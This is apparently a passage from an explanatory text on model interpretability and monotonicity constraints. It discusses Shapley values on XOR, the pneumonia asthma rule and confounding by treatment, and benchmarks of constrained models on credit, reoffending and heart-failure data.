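Five of the seven methods did worse when the formulas could contain NOT and XOR, but saliency and input × gradient did better. B-ReX had the lowest divergence in both groups of formulas, but it has an advantage because, unlike the other methods, it is designed to estimate responsibility. It also masks variables by setting them to a third value, "unassigned", which is neither true nor false. Most real models have no such neutral value for a feature.

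Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that Shapley values have problems with XOR because making one input true can raise or lower the output, depending on the other input. Suppose both inputs of an XOR are true, so the output is 0, and the baseline has both false. Whichever input becomes true first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then lowers it back to 0. Each input's Shapley value is the average of +1 and −1, which is 0, the same score an unused variable would get, even though changing either input would flip the output.

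Averaging over all four possible baselines gives a different result. The average output starts at 0.5. Revealing one input leaves it at 0.5, and revealing the second lowers it to 0, so each input gets −0.25. For the other three assignments, both inputs get −0.25 or both get +0.25, so this version always identifies them as relevant. The signs still don't show which way to change an input, because both inputs get −0.25 whether both are true or both are false.

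## A pneumonia risk model: when the data are not monotone

A network that reproduces an XOR formula correctly has to be non-monotone. For medical records, there is no known formula to check a model against. If predicted risk falls where a doctor expects it to rise, the cause may be the disease, the care that patients received, or the way the model was fitted. One model of pneumonia deaths contains likely examples of all three.

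### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

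*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. This care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) notes in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

An invented example shows how treatment can reverse the effect of asthma.

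| Patients | Death rate in intensive care | Death rate on a normal ward | Share in intensive care | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 6% | 20% | 90% | 7.4% |
| Without asthma | 3% | 10% | 10% | 9.3% |

Asthma doubles the risk at either level of care, but patients with asthma die less often overall. A model trained without the level of care as an input learns the overall rates. If a hospital used this model to decide whom to admit, it might send patients with asthma home, and they would lose the treatment that kept their death rate low.

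The evidence for this account is mostly clinical judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, reports that the project's doctors said the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. A direct test would mean withholding intensive care from some patients with asthma, which would be unethical.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it. They could have corrected the networks for asthma too, for instance by retraining them without that feature, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

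### An additive model of the same disease

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and has 46 features. The model computes the log-odds of death as

$$c + \sum_{i=1}^{46} s_i(x_i) + \sum_{(j,k) \in P} t_{jk}(x_j, x_k),$$

with a constant $c$, one curve $s_i$ for each feature and a further term $t_{jk}$ for each of the ten pairs of features in $P$. A doctor can look at every curve and change or delete it without retraining the rest. The AUC on test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for a boosted-tree model and 0.843 for logistic regression, so the model was readable without being less accurate.

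The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also learned to predict lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care.

In this model, having asthma unexpectedly lowers the predicted risk. Asthma is a yes/no feature, so unless it is part of a pair term, it lowers the prediction for every patient and the model is monotone in it. A check that looks only for changes of direction would then not detect a violation. The effect counts as a violation only if someone has specified that asthma should raise the risk.

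Other curves in the model do change direction:

- **Body temperature.** The risk is low from 36°C to 40°C, somewhat higher from 32°C to 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which would raise a 10% risk of death to about 23%.
- **Heart rate.** The risk is high from 10 to 30 beats per minute and from 125 to 200. But 91% of patients have a recorded rate of 0, meaning that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal, and these patients have a low risk. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120.
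- **Age.** The risk is flat from 18 to 50, rises until about 90 and levels off. Above 100 it appears to fall.

Whether predicted risk rises or falls with age also depends on whether the patient has cancer. Among patients with cancer, the pair term for age and cancer is highest for the youngest and declines with age, probably because childhood cancers differ from cancers that develop later in life. The age curve is flat up to 50, so the total predicted risk for a young adult with cancer can fall with age. Making the age curve monotone would therefore not make the whole model monotone in age.

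### Three sources and how to tell them apart

The relation between temperature and risk is probably not monotone in reality, since very low and very high body temperatures can both be signs of severe illness. The asthma effect comes from differences in treatment and in how early patients seek care. The fall in predicted risk above age 100 is probably an artefact of fitting, because the dataset has very few patients over 95.

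A curve's shape does not show what caused it. Caruana and colleagues also trained a model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many people with that many visits are dialysis patients, who see hospital staff once or twice a week. Like the temperature curve, this one changes direction, but here the care that patients receive explains the change.

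Selection can also change the shape of a risk curve. In the readmission model, newborns have a lower risk than infants aged 3 to 15 months. This is partly because hospitals don't discharge newborns who seem likely to need further care, so those who go home are healthier than newborns in general.

An artefact of fitting is the easiest of the three to detect. Caruana and colleagues trained the pneumonia model on 100 random resamples of the data and used the spread of the curves as error bars. Above age 90, the error bars are wide enough that the risk could be constant. Small groups produce such dips by chance, as in the earlier example of two income bands. Caruana and colleagues also mention the possibility that people who live past 100 are unusually resilient. More data could settle the question.

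More data from the same hospitals would not correct the asthma effect. In the invented example, a million patients would only make the estimates of 7.4% and 9.3% more precise. Data on each patient's care would help, because comparing patients who received the same care would show that asthma doubles the risk. In real records even this comparison can mislead, since doctors may choose intensive care for reasons they do not record. Another check is to use data from hospitals that treat asthma differently. If the effect is smaller where fewer patients with asthma go to intensive care, treatment is a likely cause.

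| Evidence | Relation that really bends | Treatment or selection | Artefact of fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bars with plenty of data | Narrow | Narrow | Usually wide, because data are scarce at that point |
| New patients from the same hospitals | Pattern remains | Pattern remains | Pattern usually disappears |
| Hospitals with different care | Pattern remains | Pattern changes | Pattern usually disappears |
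| Plausible mechanism | In the body | In care, admission or record-keeping | None needed |

Sudden jumps can also point to human decisions. The pneumonia curve jumps at ages 67 and 86. The first may be related to retirement and changes in health insurance. The second may be related to doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or it could be an artefact. In later slides, Caruana (2022) warns that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human, social or policy effects.

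These explanations remain hypotheses. Caruana and colleagues stress that the curves describe correlations, and that a curve can change when other features enter or leave the model. They say an odd detail in a curve may come from overfitting, from correlation or interaction with other variables (including unmeasured ones), or from a real phenomenon, and that they cannot yet always tell which.

### Violations in credit, crime and heart failure data

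In *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, Chen and Ye (2023) found monotonicity violations in three other datasets. They trained neural additive models, which have one small network per feature, and compared each feature's curve with what they considered reasonable.

In the clearest case, a dataset of 299 heart failure patients, the unconstrained model treats high blood pressure and diabetes as each improving a patient's chance of survival. Chen and Ye point out that models easily overfit such small datasets, which would make these effects artefacts. But treatment or selection could also explain them, as with asthma, because everyone in the data already has heart failure and is under medical care. The curves alone do not show which explanation is correct.

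In the COMPAS data on reoffending, the unconstrained model adds 0.41 to the risk score for one past felony, 0.40 for two and 0.37 for three. These decreases violate monotonicity, but they are small. In the credit data, the violation concerns the order of two features. With more than one late payment, delays of 30 to 59 days count for more than delays of 60 to 89 days.

An additive model cannot always satisfy such an order. Suppose another felony must raise the score at least as much as another misdemeanour, whatever the person's record. The felony curve must then be at least as steep everywhere as the misdemeanour curve is at its steepest. If the felony curve levels off after several offences, the misdemeanour curve must be flat everywhere, so misdemeanours would not affect the score.

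Chen and Ye therefore propose monotonic groves of neural additive models. In a grove, such features share a network and the rest keep separate curves. In the reoffending data, an additive model with monotone curves scores two felonies at 0.37 and one felony plus one misdemeanour at 0.50. The grove scores them at 0.54 and 0.53, the required order.

Training relies on slope penalties, and Chen and Ye acknowledge that they have no certificate that the trained model is monotone. When features take only a few values, such as counts of offences, a modeller can check the combinations directly.

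### The effect of constraints on accuracy

Constraints hardly changed accuracy in Chen and Ye's experiments. The table shows the error rate and, after the slash, the AUC.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Neural additive model | Monotonic grove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 6.6% / 79.5% | 6.6% / 79.8% | 6.5% / 80.2% |
| Reoffending | 33.8% / 71.9% | 34.1% / 71.8% | 34.3% / 71.9% |
| Heart failure | 20.3% / 87.0% | 18.9% / 89.8% | 17.6% / 90.6% |

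The three error rates on heart failure correspond to 15, 14 and 13 mistakes among 74 patients, about a quarter of the dataset. If the test set had 74 patients, the grove made only two fewer mistakes than the ordinary network, though the gain in error rate looks large.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* reports a larger benchmark, comparing boosted trees with and without constraints on five credit datasets, using the same data splits and tuning options for both. The table gives the range over XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, as a percentage of the unconstrained model's result. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so a higher score is worse. The last column shows the results for XGBoost with all the constraints reversed.

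| Dataset | Training cases | Constrained features | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score | Loss in AUC, reversed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.2 to 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% | 21.2% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 12.7 to 13.0% | about 4% |
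| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5 to 1.1% | −0.7 to 1.9% | 2.5% |

Constraints barely reduce performance on the two largest datasets. The German Credit test set has only 300 cases, and none of the differences on it is statistically distinguishable from zero, even when the constraints are reversed. Performance drops by far the most on Polish Bankruptcy. The benchmark attributes this to the large number of constraints relative to the size of the dataset, but five datasets are too few to rule out other causes.

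Some of the 41 constraints on Polish Bankruptcy may also be wrong. They concern financial ratios, and most of them require the risk of bankruptcy to fall as the ratio rises. Reversing the constraints made the loss in AUC only about 1.6 times as large, compared with roughly 100 times as large on Give Me Some Credit. The benchmark suggests reconsidering constraints that lower AUC about as much as reversed ones do. It did not test the constraints one by one, so it doesn't show which ones caused the loss.

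A monotonicity constraint can improve accuracy when the true relation is monotone. Krasnov and colleagues trained Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on random polynomials that increase in every input. Constraints reduced the mean squared error from 0.02 to 0.01 with two inputs, and from 16,063 to 0.05 with six. They attribute the difference to overfitting, but the targets lie between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. An unconstrained network that does so much worse has failed to learn the task, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much constraints would improve on a well-trained network. Sivaraman and colleagues provide more realistic evidence of a benefit, since their retrained networks had a lower error on Boston house prices.

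Tan (2026) argues in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that comparing constrained and unconstrained models is the wrong test for regulated lending. Lenders often summarise a borrower's history in figures such as the average or highest balance, then feed these into constrained boosted trees. If each summary rises with every past balance, the whole process is already monotone. The useful comparison is then between two monotone models, because an unconstrained model is not a real alternative.

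In Tan's experiments on synthetic data, using a fixed set of summaries gave an AUC up to 0.019 lower than using a monotone network that learned how quickly to discount old balances. The gap was largest when the true rate of discounting was far from the rates in the fixed set. Tan also reports that the monotone network performed about as well as unconstrained networks. But the synthetic outcomes came from monotone rules, so these results don't show how much a monotonicity constraint hurts performance when the true relation isn't monotone.

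### Whether to constrain the model

One argument for constraints is that an institution must be able to justify its decisions. Tan considers a model that violates the required direction inadmissible however accurate it is, but presents this as a normative choice, not a legal requirement. Chen and Ye add that violations can create bad incentives. If a score treats a longer delay as less serious than a shorter one, a borrower who is already late might gain by waiting another month.

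Constraints also make explanations more useful, because applicants such as Joel could no longer overshoot a target. They rule out some patterns a model could otherwise learn from noise. Sartor and colleagues argue that building in prior knowledge this way can improve a network's performance and reduce the data it needs.

The pneumonia model shows that a monotonicity constraint can hide problems in the data. If the researchers of the 1990s had required asthma to raise the predicted risk, they would not have seen the rule that alerted them to the problem with their data. They would also have had less reason to suspect the effects of chest pain and lung disease.

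The constraint would only have made the model give patients with and without asthma the same risk, which would still be too low for those with asthma. In the invented example, if one patient in ten has asthma, both groups would get 9.1%, but 20% of those with asthma would die on a normal ward. Other features could also take over part of the asthma effect. The pneumonia data include wheezing, for example, and a model constrained only on asthma might learn that wheezing lowers the risk.

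Supporters of constraints can reply that modellers needn't apply them blindly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* recommends plotting the unconstrained model first and constraining only features with a well-supported direction. It advises leaving features such as age unconstrained unless the plots support a direction, because their effect on credit risk is often U-shaped. Plotting the unconstrained model would have exposed the asthma pattern before a constraint removed it.

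Caruana and colleagues prefer to let experts inspect the curves and repair them by hand. Experts can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, which a constraint would not do. But inspecting the curves takes much more work in a large model. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, while the readmission model has more than 4,000, of which the paper discusses only a few. In a model that large, constraints on features with an obvious direction could at least prevent some errors that nobody would find by reading the curves.

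The two approaches are compatible. In the 2022 slides, Caruana enforces monotonicity to remove the fall in risk above age 100. This is a good use of a constraint, because the fall is probably noise and the constraint could worsen predictions for only the few patients in that range.

Even a test on new patients could favour the wrong model for asthma. If the same hospitals treated the test patients in the same way, those with asthma would again have a lower death rate, and a model in which asthma raises the risk would look less accurate. The slides describe the original model as correct for actuarial use, since an insurer wants to predict deaths under existing care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how likely patients are to die without that care, but the test data contain few patients with asthma who went without it.
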